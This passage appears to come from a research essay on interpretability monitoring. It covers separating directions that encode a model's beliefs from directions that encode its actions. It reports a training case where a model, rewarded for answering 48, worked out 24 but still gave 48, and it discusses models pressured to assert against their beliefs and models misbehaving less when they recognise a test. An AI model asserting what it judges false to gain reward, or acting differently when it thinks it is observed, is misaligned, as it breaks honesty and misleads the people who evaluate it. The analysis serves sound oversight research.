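Anthropic describes a case in which a model's assertion differed from its judgment, though it had not been instructed to lie. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 received a higher reward for answering 48 to a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24. In one transcript, it worked out 24 several times but kept writing 48, with remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident". Its last line of algebra gives 24, but its final answer is 48.

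Anthropic's researchers traced the 48 to a feature they call "say 48", which was already active while the model read the problem. They also gave an oracle an activation from the problem statement, and it output "the standard answer is 48". The feature's name describes an action, while the oracle's output describes a belief about the problem. The model's algebra was correct, which favours the action reading, since a model that believed the area was 48 would have had some reason to doubt its working. The model may also have held both a remembered answer and a calculated one.

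Asking the model for half of the area would help to separate these possibilities. It would answer 24 if it relied on a remembered area of 48, and 12 if it relied on its own calculation. A mere trigger for "48" would produce that number or have no effect. A truth probe that tracks the model's judgment should also score "the area is 24" higher on the same transcript, even as the model writes 48.

Researchers could collect more such cases from MASK, a benchmark that, as Heidari and colleagues describe it, establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to assert the opposite. They used its prompts only as test examples and left out the stage that elicits the belief. With that stage included, every prompt on which the model gives in to the pressure is a crossed case for a truth direction. The elicited belief is also something the model asserts, but without the same reason to assert something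 else.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a company monitors the 1,000 chat requests from the earlier example, including 50 harmful ones that the model answers. If the operators mistake a refusal direction for one that represents a judgment of harm, the monitor misses all 50.

The opposite mistake can lead operators to miss the same 50 requests. If they take a judgment of harm for a sign of refusal, they may not review requests with high readings, because they expect the model to decline them. In that case, all 500 harmful requests have high readings, including the 50 that the model answers.

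Suppressing a mislabelled direction can also mislead evaluators. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it represents as real and in none of those it represents as tests. If it represents 400 of 1,000 test scenarios as tests, it misbehaves in 60 of the other 600, or 6% of the total. Suppressing its representation of being tested would raise this to 10%, the rate to expect in real use. Suppressing only its disposition to mention tests would leave the rate at 6%, so evaluators would underestimate misbehaviour in real use and lose the remarks that might have warned them.

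A direct effect on behaviour causes the opposite error. Suppose that suppressing "test recognition" makes refusals fall by 10 percentage points. An evaluator might conclude that the model had been refusing partly because it thought it was being tested. If Feng and colleagues' proportions applied, about 5 of those points would come from interfering with refusal itself, so the evaluator would overestimate how much the model changes its behaviour when it thinks it is being tested.

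Suppressing a direction that carries a belief also disrupts other behaviour that depends on that belief. A developer who is tired of a coding agent's remarks about tests might remove the direction behind them, thinking it encodes only a verbal habit. The agent could then treat a practice database as real and refuse to delete records that the exercise requires it to delete, or try to warn customers who do not exist. Similarly, someone who removed a truth direction to correct a supposed bias towards the word "True" could weaken the model's conclusions in tasks where that word never appears. An experimenter who checked only for remarks about tests in the first case, and only for the word "True" in the second, would record both edits as successes.
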